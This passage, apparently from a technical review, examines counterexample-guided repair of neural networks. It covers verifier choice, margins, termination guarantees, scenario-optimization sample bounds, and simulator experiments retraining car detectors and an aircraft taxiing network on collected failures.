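$$x_N = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{N+2}.$$

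Each counterexample is larger than the last, so the current model fails on it. But all of them are below 1/2, so $\theta$ stays below 1/2 however long the loop runs, and the model keeps failing on every input from 1/2 to 1.

This sequence is very unlucky. If the verifier instead picked each counterexample uniformly at random from the inputs that still fail, the failing stretch would halve on average with each repair, and its expected length after ten repairs would be about 0.001. It would never vanish, because a random draw has zero probability of landing exactly on 1. The example therefore rules out a guarantee for early-exit verifiers, but it is little evidence of how they usually perform.

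### A spread-out set needs a margin

Suppose the engineer instead ignores violations and spreads five examples evenly, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The smallest $\theta$ that passes at all five is 0.9, so inputs above 0.9 still fail, though each is within 0.1 of an example. Raising the minimum output required at each example from 0 to 0.1 gives $\theta = 1$ and removes every failure.

The same reasoning works for any model whose output can't change too fast. Suppose that

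- every admissible input lies within a distance $\delta$ of some chosen example,
- $g(\theta, x)$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs (the smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant), and
- the retrained network has $g(\theta, x_i) \ge L\delta$ at every chosen example $x_i$.

Take any admissible input $x$ and let $x_i$ be the nearest example. Then

$$g(\theta, x) \;\ge\; g(\theta, x_i) - L\,\lVert x - x_i\rVert \;\ge\; L\delta - L\delta \;=\; 0,$$

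so the network passes at $x$. In the example above, $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, which gives the margin of 0.1.

The distance $\delta$ is a covering radius like the one farthest-first selection is meant to reduce, but it must cover every admissible input, not just the candidate pool.

A set like this normally includes satisfying examples. If the model started at $\theta = 0.6$, it would already pass at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with the required margin. Dropping those three examples would do no harm in this model, because raising $\theta$ raises every output. In a network with many parameters, however, keeping them could prevent a repair at 0.9 from causing a new failure at 0.3.

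The margin has drawbacks. Six examples at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 also have a covering radius of 0.1, but with a margin of 0.1 they force $\theta$ up to 1.1, which is more than the property requires. In a classifier, two similar inputs with different labels can't both have a large margin. The engineer also needs a value of $L$ that holds for the network after retraining. A simple upper bound is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. Six layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 3 give a bound of 729, even if the whole network never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 10.

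The larger problem is the number of examples. Suppose there are $d$ inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two points is the largest difference in any one input. Each example then covers a cube with sides of $2\delta$ and a volume of $(2\delta)^d$, so covering everything takes at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{2\delta}\right)^{d}$$

examples. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is 5 examples for one input, 25 for two, 3,125 for five and almost 10 million for ten. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. If each pixel may change by up to 0.03 in either direction, a covering radius of 0.01 takes three values per pixel, or about $10^{374}$ pictures. Full coverage is realistic for a controller with a handful of sensor readings, but not for images.

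### A margin also spreads out the counterexamples

The same inequality can guarantee that the repair loop stops. Suppose each repair must achieve a margin of at least $m$ at every listed counterexample, so that $g \ge m$ there, and the same $L$ holds for every network the loop produces. A new counterexample has $g < 0$, so it must be more than $m/L$ away from all the listed ones. A bounded region has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must stop as long as each repair succeeds, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

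In the one-parameter example, a margin of 0.1 makes each repair raise $\theta$ by more than 0.1. Even in the worst case, an early-exit verifier then finishes within ten repairs, with $\theta$ between 1 and 1.1.

With a margin, a growing list of counterexamples spreads out without any diversity rule. The argument has two weak points. Retraining can make a network's output change faster, so a single $L$ may not hold throughout. The number of separated points that fit in the region also grows with dimension as quickly as the number of examples needed to cover it, so for images the loop could in theory run for an impractically long time.

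### Where the loop stops and where it can run for ever

Boetius and colleagues studied the loop without a margin. Apart from the last row, these results assume an optimal verifier.

| Model | Admissible inputs | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| Linear classifier, single ReLU neuron | Box | Yes |
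| Neural network | Bounded region | Not settled in 2023 |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | No |
| Any of these, with an early-exit verifier | Any | No |

The positive results also require a linear property, one whose satisfaction function is linear in the model's output. For a linear model, the worst input in a region with flat sides is then always at one of finitely many corners. Once a corner is on the list, the model passes there, so if the verifier returns that corner again as the worst input, every input passes and the loop stops. The number of repairs therefore can't exceed the number of corners.

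That number can be enormous. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, while one with 784 inputs has about $10^{236}$. The guarantee doesn't hold for the early-exit verifier because it can return points that aren't corners, as it did with $\theta - x$.

A single ReLU neuron is a nonlinear function that outputs zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, whichever is larger. When one input increases and the others stay fixed, the output either never falls or never rises. You can therefore start from any worst input, move along each axis in turn to a side of the box without reducing the violation, and end at a corner that is just as bad.

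This reasoning fails for a whole network. The worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move whenever the parameters change, so there is no finite list of places to check.

For unbounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues construct a network that the loop may never repair even if it always uses the worst counterexample. In its simplest version,

$$g(\theta, x) = \max(0, \theta - x) + \max(0, -\theta) - 1, \qquad J(\theta) = \max(0, -\theta),$$

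and $x$ can be any real number. $J$ is lowest when $\theta$ is zero or positive, so the loop might start at $\theta = 0$. The worst violation is then $-1$, for example at $x = 0$. Passing there with a positive $\theta$ requires $\theta \ge 1$. At $\theta = 1$ the input $x = 1$ is a worst counterexample, which pushes $\theta$ up to 2, and so on without end. Setting $\theta = -1$ would meet the property for every $x$, but the loop never chooses it, because at each round some positive $\theta$ passes at every listed counterexample and has a lower $J$. Each repair takes the model further from the solution.

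The construction depends on counterexamples that can move away without bound. Pixel values and sensor readings are bounded, so the result doesn't apply directly to most real properties. Boetius and colleagues left the bounded case open.

### How the two kinds of verifier compared in practice

Boetius and colleagues then ran the loop on four kinds of network. They repaired a small MNIST image classifier 50 times, each time for a different group of 25 training images whose labels had to stay the same when pixels changed by up to 0.03. They also repaired 34 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks had to avoid rating "clear of conflict" as the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The third kind was a 20-neuron network that predicts whether two particles will collide, which they repaired for 100 groups of inputs. Finally,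 they repaired 50 index networks that predict which block of a sorted list contains a given number.

They ran the same verification program in two modes, either stopping at the first counterexample or searching until it had found the worst. Each search returned a single counterexample, so the comparison was about quality and not quantity. The slides for Boetius and colleagues' conference talk give these results:

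| Network | Cases | Worst counterexample took fewer repairs | First found took fewer repairs | Worst counterexample was faster | First found was faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 100 | 56% | 28% | 9% | 10% |
| Index networks | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | 50 | 56% | 20% | 6% | 86% |
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 79% | 18% | 0% | 97% |

The remaining cases were failed repairs or ties, where a tie in running time means a difference of no more than 30 seconds. Using the worst counterexample usually required fewer repairs on three of the four tasks. On the two larger kinds of network, finding the worst counterexample took so long that stopping at the first one was nearly always faster overall.

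The ACAS Xu row understates how much using the worst counterexample helped. With the optimal verifier, the loop repaired only 28 of the 34 networks within the three-hour limit, while with the early-exit verifier it repaired all 34. The six unfinished networks account for all of the 18% of cases in which using the first counterexample found took fewer repairs, so using the worst counterexample never took more repairs when both methods finished.

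The loop showed no sign of running for ever with either verifier. Some repairs failed because they ran out of time or because retraining couldn't remove the listed counterexamples, but none took an exceptionally high number of rounds. Retraining required a margin of 0.0001, which by the argument above helps to prevent endless small corrections. But in theory a margin that small still allows a huge number of counterexamples, so it can't explain why the loop finished as quickly as it did. The choice of verifier also made little difference to the repaired networks' accuracy on their original tasks, with medians within half a percentage point of each other.

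Starting with a fast falsifier often worked better than using either verifier alone. On MNIST, Boetius and colleagues ran PGD from ten random starting points and switched to the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no more counterexamples. This was the fastest method in 70% of cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone and 0% for the optimal verifier. PGD was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and could find larger violations, so it sometimes gave the benefit of severe counterexamples in much less time.

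PGD generally found no counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, was about ten times as fast as the verifier on those networks. Using it often reduced the number of repairs, but sometimes it increased that number or slowed the final verification. The time saved by using a falsifier therefore depends on the network as well as the falsifier's speed.

None of these methods selects counterexamples for diversity. The experiments compare severe counterexamples with arbitrary ones, but compare neither with a diverse set.

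### Repair without a loop

For linear regression models with one input, the worst input for each property is always at one end of an interval, so Boetius and colleagues gave an optimization program both ends of every interval at the start instead of searching for counterexamples. Their models predict a number's position in a sorted list. With a permitted error of 100 positions, the method succeeded for 72% of models, compared with 58% and 30% for two counterexample-guided methods. With a permitted error of 150, the success rates were 97%, 94% and 77%.

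The new method finds a repair whenever one exists, so no repair could make the other 28% of models meet the tighter limit. The comparison put the two other methods at a disadvantage by allowing them at most two and five rounds of repair. Still, a fixed set of examples chosen in advance can work better than a search for failures when theory identifies the inputs that matter.

Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, avoid the loop in a more general way. They write the network and the property as one logical formula and use a solver to look for parameters that make the property true for all inputs at once. The result needs no further repair. But even verifying a fixed ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and searching for the parameters as well puts the problem in a class believed to be harder still. Their method works for networks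 with up to a few hundred parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000.

### Do better counterexamples help in program synthesis?

Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a specification, uses the same loop. A learner proposes a program, a verifier returns an input on which the program is wrong, and the learner proposes another. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether choosing the counterexamples well would let the loop solve problems it otherwise couldn't. They put all possible examples in a fixed order, such as from shortest to longest, and compared a verifier that returns the smallest counterexample, meaning the first in that order, with one that returns any counterexample. If the order runs from the largest violation to the least, the smallest counterexample corresponds to the worst one in network repair.

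In their illustration, the learner must find a rectangle on a grid of whole numbers. The correct one has corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the learner starts by accepting every point. If counterexamples are ordered by distance from the centre, the smallest can be (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which lie just outside the four sides and determine the rectangle. With arbitrary counterexamples, which might be thousands of steps away, it's not obvious that the learner would ever finish.

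Jha and Seshia proved that, in general, a learner gains no extra power from a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample, meaning the earliest in a fixed order. Suppose an ordinary verifier returns the twelfth example in the order. The learner goes in order through the earlier examples that its program accepts, and for each one submits a test program that accepts only that example. The verifier returns a counterexample exactly when the example should have been rejected, so the first one it returns is the smallest. After a few extra queries, the learner has the same information as if the verifier had returned the smallest counterexample at the start.

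The proof requires that only finitely many examples come before any given one. With $\theta - x$, there are infinitely many inputs between a mild counterexample and the worst one at $x = 1$, so the learner can't check them one by one. The theorem also covers only which problems the loop can eventually solve, not how many queries it takes, so it is consistent with the finding that using the worst counterexample reduces the number of repairs.

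Restricting counterexamples to those close to known correct behaviour changes which problems the loop can solve. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) considered a verifier that returns only counterexamples smaller than some example the correct program is known to accept. If the correct program accepts the numbers up to some limit, every counterexample is larger than every accepted number, so this verifier never corrects the learner. The restriction does let a learner with limited memory solve some other problems that it otherwise could not, but a learner that can store everything only loses the ability to solve some problems.

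When there are finitely many candidate programs, the loop always stops if each example rules out at least one of them. Jha and Seshia show that the number of examples it needs is at least the teaching dimension, the number a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest program in the class. If each program accepts the whole numbers up to a limit between 0 and 9, two examples are enough: the largest number the program should accept and the next one up. Other classes need far more. Suppose the correct program accepts nothing, and each of 100 wrong programs accepts a different single number. Each example then rules out only one wrong program, so the learner needs 100 examples.

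Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard. Each example rules out some of the wrong programs, and ruling them all out with as few examples as possible is the set cover problem. In this problem, two examples are redundant if they rule out the same wrong programs, however far apart they are. Nobody can list every wrong network and check which examples exclude it, so engineers use distance and size of violation instead.

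### How many random examples are enough?

Scenario optimization gives up the aim of removing every failure and asks how many random examples make failures rare. The engineer draws $N$ inputs independently from a probability distribution and finds the best parameters that pass at all of them. The violation probability $V$ is the chance that the resulting model fails on a new input from the same distribution. The main theorem, which *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) uses to choose the number of samples, limits the chance that $V$ is larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a model with $k$ adjustable parameters, its standard form is

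$$\Pr\left[V > \varepsilon\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With the model $\theta - x$ and inputs drawn evenly from 0 to 1, the repaired $\theta$ is the largest input drawn, and $V = 1 - \theta$. $V$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if all $N$ draws fall below $1 - \varepsilon$, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The formula gives the same value for $k = 1$. With 90 draws, the engineer can be 99% confident that at most 5% of inputs still fail.

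Only the largest draw affects the answer here. Samples whose removal would change the solution are called support constraints, and a problem with $k$ parameters has at most $k$ of them. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) explains that the bound is exact when the number of support constraints is always $k$, and otherwise overstates the risk. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) replaces $k$ in the theorem with Helly's dimension, which can be smaller.

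The number of samples therefore depends on the number of parameters and not on the number of inputs, so it avoids the explosion that makes covering impossible for images. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), which applies the approach to controllers, uses an explicit formula for a sufficient number of samples. A common version, for confidence $1 - \beta$, is

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + k\right).$$

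For 13,000 parameters, a tolerance of 1% and 99% confidence, it gives about 2.6 million samples.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, however. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) requires that the sampled problem always have a single best solution and that, for each fixed sample, the constraint be convex in the parameters. With a convex constraint, if two settings of the parameters pass, so does every setting on the straight line between them. This isn't true of a two-layer network with one weight per layer and no activation function, whose output is $w_1 w_2 x$, when the output must be at least 1 at $x = 1$. The weights (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5) both pass, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives an output of 0 and fails.

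Even where the theorem applies, the failures that remain may be the worst ones. After 90 draws in the one-parameter example, the inputs that still fail are those closest to 1, where the original model had its largest violations. Random sampling rarely finds these inputs, but a worst-case search would find them immediately.

An engineer can combine random sampling with worst-case selection by drawing 90 inputs, repairing the model only at the worst of them, and checking that it passes at the rest. In the example, this gives the same $\theta$ as using all 90 as constraints, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The same is true of any problem that meets the theorem's conditions, because if a solution for part of the sample passes at every sampled input, it is also the solution for the whole sample.

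For a neural network, the engineer can get a similar guarantee by testing after the repair. If a network fails on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that it passes all $n$ fresh random tests is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Passing 299 tests therefore gives 95% confidence that it fails on at most 1% of inputs, with no assumption about convexity or the number of parameters. If the network fails a test and the engineer adds that input to the retraining set, the retrained network needs 299 new tests.

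## Which choice worked better on simulated road and runway scenes?

On simulated roads, retraining on varied failures worked better overall than retraining on failures from the region where they were most common, but all the varied sets worked about equally well. On a simulated runway, adding ordinary varied images worked better than adding images from the places where the aircraft tended to fail. The experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and most come from overlapping groups of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley.

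Simulators suit this comparison because labels cost nothing, so an engineer can collect as many failures as computing time allows.

### Four ways of collecting failures for a car detector

Dreossi and colleagues built their road scenes, which have 14 settings, by pasting up to three of 36 car models onto one of 35 backgrounds. A person marks the drivable area of each background once, and the program shrinks each car according to its distance.

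They retrained squeezeDet, a network for self-driving cars that draws a box around each car it finds. A box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. A scene was a counterexample if the network's precision or recall on it fell below 75%. After training on 1,500 random scenes, the network had a precision of 98.5% and a recall of 98.4% on 750 others.

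Dreossi and colleagues then collected 1,500 counterexamples with each of four methods, added half to the training set and kept the rest for testing. The methods were uniform random sampling, Halton sampling (which spreads the scenes more evenly), cross-entropy sampling (which moves towards regions with many failures), and uniform sampling with a minimum distance of 0.5 between counterexamples. For comparison, they retrained another network after ordinary augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original images.

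They tested every network on all four sets of held-out failures and on a fifth set that mixed them. The table gives the average gains over the original network, in percentage points.

| Images added | Precision gain | Recall gain | Search time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 | none |
| Uniform random failures | 14.43 | 14.56 | 30 seconds |
| Halton failures | 16.05 | 14.57 (13.32 when recalculated) | 92 seconds |
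| Cross-entropy failures | 16.11 | 6.18 | not given |
| Failures with a minimum distance | 14.95 | 14.26 | 55 seconds |

All four sets of failures raised precision about three times as much as ordinary augmentation did. Recall rose by a similar amount for every set except the cross-entropy one.

Retraining on the cross-entropy set raised recall by 21 points on held-out failures of its own kind, but by only 2 to 4 points on the other four test sets. Retraining on uniform random failures raised recall by 24 points on the cross-entropy failures and by 11 to 14 points on the other four. The cross-entropy set gave slightly higher precision than the uniform set on every test. Its network therefore drew fewer false boxes but missed many more cars, which is probably the worse mistake for a self-driving car.

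Halton sampling gave the smallest gains of the four methods on the cross-entropy failures, 19 points in precision and 18 in recall. This fits the concern that an evenly spread set may contain too few examples from a dense cluster of failures to correct the network there.

### Did diversity explain the Halton result?

Dreossi and colleagues concluded that Halton sampling tends to do best when precision and recall are considered together. They attributed this to its more diverse pictures, from which the network can learn new features, but their numbers give little support for this explanation.

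Dreossi and colleagues report a recall gain of 14.57 points for Halton sampling, but the five Halton scores in their results table average to a gain of 13.32, which is lower than the gain for uniform sampling or for sampling with a minimum distance. The uniform scores average to a gain of 14.57, so a copying error is the likely cause. The version in conference proceedings contains the same mismatch. With the corrected figure, the three methods are effectively tied. The mean of the precision and recall gains is 14.7 points for Halton, 14.6 with a minimum distance and 14.5 for uniform sampling.

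The minimum-distance set was a weak test of diversity because its threshold was too low. Any change of background or car model counts as at least 1, so a threshold of 0.5 can reject a scene only if it has the same background and car models as an earlier one. Two random scenes share a background about once in 35 pairs, and share both far less often. In a separate search of 10,000 scenes, uniform sampling found 103 counterexamples without the minimum distance and 96 with it, so the rule seems to have rejected very few scenes.

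Halton sampling spreads out the scenes that the program tries, but the retraining set contains only the failures. If the network fails mainly on a few backgrounds, the Halton failures will come mainly from those backgrounds. Dreossi and colleagues do not report how far apart the failures in each set were, which we would need to know to check the diversity explanation.

The search figures are also hard to reconcile. Halton sampling took about three times as long as uniform sampling to find each counterexample, which Dreossi and colleagues describe as a trade-off for more diversity. Yet in the search of 10,000 scenes it found 287 counterexamples, nearly three times as many as uniform sampling. If both sets of figures are right, each Halton scene took more than eight times as long to try, although generating a Halton point takes almost no computing. The large difference in the number of failures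 is also odd, because over a long search both methods should find failures at about the rate they occur in the space. Perhaps 10,000 Halton points still covered the 14 dimensions unevenly, in which case the method didn't provide the diversity that was supposed to explain its success.

The results are averages of five experiments, with no indication of how much the five varied. The original network's precision was 62% on one set of uniformly sampled failures and 70% on another. This suggests that precision can differ between sets collected in the same way by much more than the one or two points that separate the methods. Comparing networks on the same test set removes some of this variation, but a gap of one point is still weak evidence.

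The experiment can't show whether satisfying examples help, because every added set contained only counterexamples. It didn't test adding 750 new random scenes, of which about eight would have been failures, since about 1% of random scenes were. That test would have shown how much of the gain came from the failures and how much from having new scenes. Ordinary augmentation can't replace this test, because it only alters existing pictures.

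### Repeated rounds of retraining

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the whole process with uniform sampling. In each round they tried adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the training set, chose the best network, and searched for its failures.

Adding more counterexamples did not always help. In the first round, adding 255 raised precision on held-out failures from 70% to 82% and recall from 80% to 92%. The largest set, with 750, raised them to 80% and 91%, although it takes about three times as long to collect.

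Generating the failures took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They treat the growing search time as an informal measure of assurance in the network. Search time is a reasonable measure of how rare the remaining failures are under uniform sampling, but it doesn't measure how severe they are, and another search method might find them faster.

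Some old failures also came back. The best network from the second round had 86% precision on the failures held out in the first round. All four networks trained in the third round did worse on them, with precision between 71% and 84%, even though the first-round training examples were still in the training set. Ordinary retraining allows this because it doesn't treat old counterexamples as hard constraints, unlike the repair loop that Boetius and colleagues studied.

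### Using error tables to target the search

An error table has one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature of the scene. Some columns record settings that the generator controls, such as brightness and car positions, and others record descriptions, such as a car's colour or the direction it faces. An engineer can count which categories occur together to find patterns that a single failure wouldn't reveal. In one table of 500 counterexamples, the combination of a forest road, a white car facing away and other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times.

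For numerical features, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures vary most. They interpret the result inconsistently. They first say that a feature with a large value in this direction hardly matters, because the network fails however the feature varies, but they later treat large values for car position, brightness and contrast as evidence that the network is sensitive to those features. The first reading makes more sense if the table contains only failures, since failures at every level of brightness suggest that brightness isn't the cause.

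The category counts were easier to interpret. The cars that appeared most often in failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, all with unusual designs. The most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre, where the dense detail led the network to draw false boxes. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the generator to the regions identified in the table, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, about three times as many as with uniform sampling.

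They then retrained the original network on 250 images from this targeted search. On the four test sets for which they give results, its precision was within 1.5 points of the network retrained on 750 uniform failures, and its recall was within about 3 points. They describe this as similar accuracy from a third of the images. However, in the repeated rounds, 255 untargeted failures also did about as well as 750. So 250 images may have been enough without targeting, and a fair test would compare the targeted set with 250 uniform failures. There is better evidence that error tables make failures quicker to find.

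Targeting the search this way also gave better recall on uniformly sampled failures, 87% compared with 78% for the cross-entropy set. Both methods concentrate on regions with many failures, so that alone doesn't explain the cross-entropy set's low recall.

### Turning one failure into a class of scenes

An engineer who understands a failure can describe a class of similar scenes and train on random examples from that class. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2018) introduced a programming language for writing such descriptions and tested it with squeezeDet on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

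One experiment began with 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by taking screenshots of automated driving in the game. The team suspected that the detector would struggle when one car partly hid another, so they wrote a description of such scenes and replaced 250 randomly chosen images with ones that fit it. The training set stayed the same size, so no gain could come from more data. The averages over eight training runs, with their reported spread, were as follows.

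| Test images | Measure | Original images | With 5% overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping cars | Precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Overlapping cars | Recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Original kind | Precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Original kind | Recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by about 6 points, with no loss on the original kind of image. The change in recall is too small to be clear, given the spread. The 250 images were random examples of a difficult situation, including any that the network already handled. The experiment is therefore evidence for adding unfiltered examples of a hard case, but it doesn't compare this with adding only the failures.

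Another experiment started from a single failure, in which the detector mistook one car for three. To find out why, the team varied one or two features of the scene at a time and generated 150 images for each variation. Precision rose from 33% on the original image to 80% when the car's model and colour varied, but only to 51% when the background varied, so the background seemed to matter least. Further variations suggested that the detector failed because of the car's closeness to the camera and the angle of view.

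They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and tested the network on general scenes with one to four cars.

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |
| Cars close to the camera at any angle | 87.4 | 91.6 |

The broadest replacement set gave the highest precision, while altered copies of the one failed image lowered precision. All three sets slightly lowered recall. *Scenic* doesn't report the spread of these results, so the gap of about 1 point between the shallow-angle set and no replacement could be chance. The gap of almost 9 points between altered copies of the failed image and scenes that generalize the failure is more convincing. It supports using varied examples related to the same failure, which is different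 from spreading examples over the whole input space.

### Ordinary images against failure-prone images on a runway

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) made a comparison missing from the road experiments. They retrained TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. Its network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing from pictures taken by a camera on the wing. A separate controller uses these estimates to steer.

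Each test was a 30-second run in a flight simulator. The program varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline. To pass, it had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there.

The original system passed in 55% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway entirely in 9%. It did badly in the dim light of early morning and at an intersection with another runway, where the usual markings were missing. It also failed on some clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected that the aircraft's own shadow was causing the network's errors. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared. Replacing the network's estimates with the true position removed the failures they retested, so the steering controller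 was not at fault.

They then trained new networks on sets the same size as the original. The generic set sampled scenes at random from the same description used for testing, and a variant used Halton sampling. The specialized set gave more weight to the two areas where the retrained network still did badly. Images from the 400 metres around the intersection went from 20% to 50% of the set, and images from the first 400 metres of the runway went from 20% to 35%.

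| Training set | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Generic | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialized | 86% | 0.5% |

The largest improvement came from the generic set, which didn't target failures. This was partly because its training scenes matched the test conditions, while the original set had gaps that the Berkeley team did not know about in advance.

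The Halton result is better evidence for even coverage than the road-scene result. The one-point difference in runs that met the requirement could easily be chance, but the share of runs that left the runway fell from 3.9% to 0.6%, too large a drop to explain by the random choice of test runs. The drop could still reflect luck in training, since the comparison seems to involve one network of each kind. This Halton set covered all admissible scenes, including those the original network handled well, so its result doesn't show that an evenly spread set of failures alone would help.

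The specialized network had the best overall score. Near the intersection it rarely left the runway, though it still typically drifted several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway it did worse than the generic and Halton networks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the engineer cares more about the average run or the most dangerous ones.

In the most direct comparison, Fremont and colleagues enlarged the generic network's training and validation sets by 20% with one of three kinds of image, then trained the network for another 20 passes through the data.

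| Extra images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (the generic network before further training) | 82% |
| More generic images | 85% |
| Images from where cross-entropy sampling found failures | 82% |
| Images from the runway intersection | 73% |

The cross-entropy sampler found the weak areas. About 95% of its scenes started between 1,200 and 1,600 metres along the runway, around the intersection, and most of the rest were near the beginning. Training on these scenes still gave no overall gain, while adding the same number of ordinary images raised the score by 3 points. Concentrating entirely on the intersection lowered it by 9 points.

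The proportion of hard examples isn't enough to predict how well a training set works. The last set had about the same share of intersection images as the specialized set, which gave the best result. The intersection images came from a 200-metre band that held 10% of the generic images. Adding 20% more images, all from that band, raised its share to 25%. In the specialized set, half of the images came from a 400-metre stretch that included the band, so about 25% came from the band itself. But the specialized set was used to train a new network, while the intersection images were given to a network that had already learned from generic ones. The specialized set also included more images from the beginning of the runway. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

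None of the three sets consisted only of counterexamples. The cross-entropy set came from areas where failures were likely, but it could also include images that the network already handled. The results therefore compare broad sampling with narrow sampling, not with counterexamples alone.

Failures were also much more common on the runway than in the road scenes. The generic network still failed in 18% of random runs, so ordinary sampling often reached conditions it handled badly. Only about 1% of random road scenes were failures, so an engineer would have to add many ordinary images to include a useful number of failures. The advantage of generic images on the runway may not extend to networks that rarely fail.

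### Which failures matter to the whole vehicle?

Counting misclassified images gives every mistake equal weight, but many mistakes by a car's detector don't affect safety. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* gives the example of a network that fails to recognize a vehicle too far away to be a hazard. The same mistake about a nearby vehicle that has drifted slightly onto the wrong side of the road could cause a collision.

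The paper describes a way to find detector mistakes that can make a vehicle unsafe. The engineer simulates the vehicle first with a detector that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. The detector's answer doesn't matter if the vehicle is safe in both simulations, and a better detector can't prevent the crash if it crashes in both. The search for counterexamples can then concentrate on situations where the vehicle is safe with the perfect detector but not with the faulty one. This is a form of worst-case selection that ranks mistakes by their effect on the vehicle instead of by the network's loss.

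The emergency-braking experiment tested retraining in a whole system. Its network classified images from a simulated car by whether they showed a cow on the road. The team made 1,000 images and used 80% for training, and the network reached 95% accuracy on the test set. They then added the misclassified test images to the training data and retrained. The car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed, because the new network detected it earlier and so the car braked sooner.

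Impact speed is a useful measure for a braking system because a slower collision usually does less harm, and a pass-or-fail result would have hidden this improvement. The result is only weak evidence about counterexamples, however, because the retraining set probably contained very few. The paper's accuracies on the misclassified images are 0, 11, 67, 77 and 89%, which correspond to zero, one, six, seven and eight out of nine. An error rate of 5% on the 200 images outside the training set would also give about ten failures. Adding nine or ten images to 800 is a weak test of whether retraining can prevent a crash, and the experiment had no diverse set for comparison.

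A related experiment tried to focus training on confident mistakes by adding a tolerance to the loss, so that narrow mistakes went unpenalized. With no tolerance, accuracy was 69% on the original test set and 11% on the nine counterexamples. With a tolerance of 0.1, it was 50% and 89%. The paper interprets this as a trade-off between the two accuracies, but calls the result very preliminary. The apparent gain may not be real, because 50% is what guessing would achieve with two equally common labels, and the average log loss was close to 0.69, the value for a network that gives each label a probability of one half. A network that had learned almost nothing could still do well on the nine counterexamples if most had the same label.

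### Adding fresh starting states to failures

A retraining set can also combine both approaches by keeping known failures and adding a new random sample each time. Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used this method to train a neural network that steers a simulated car-like robot. They specified the task in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time. The robot had to slow down and stay inside one region for a set period, then move to a goal and remain there, without entering an obstacle. The logic gives each run a robustness score, which measures how well the whole run satisfies the requirements.

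After initial training on random starting states and layouts, each round had three steps:

1. Sample starting states and layouts at random, and keep only those from which the robot violates the requirement.
2. Draw a fresh random sample without checking which cases pass, and combine it with the violating cases.
3. Train the controller on the combined set.

The fresh sample will usually include satisfying examples, and more of them as the controller improves. They have little direct influence on training, because raising a positive score lowers the loss only one hundredth as much as reducing a violation by the same amount. They can still act as a safeguard, because if a change to the network makes one of them fail, its loss starts to rise at the full rate and training counteracts the change.

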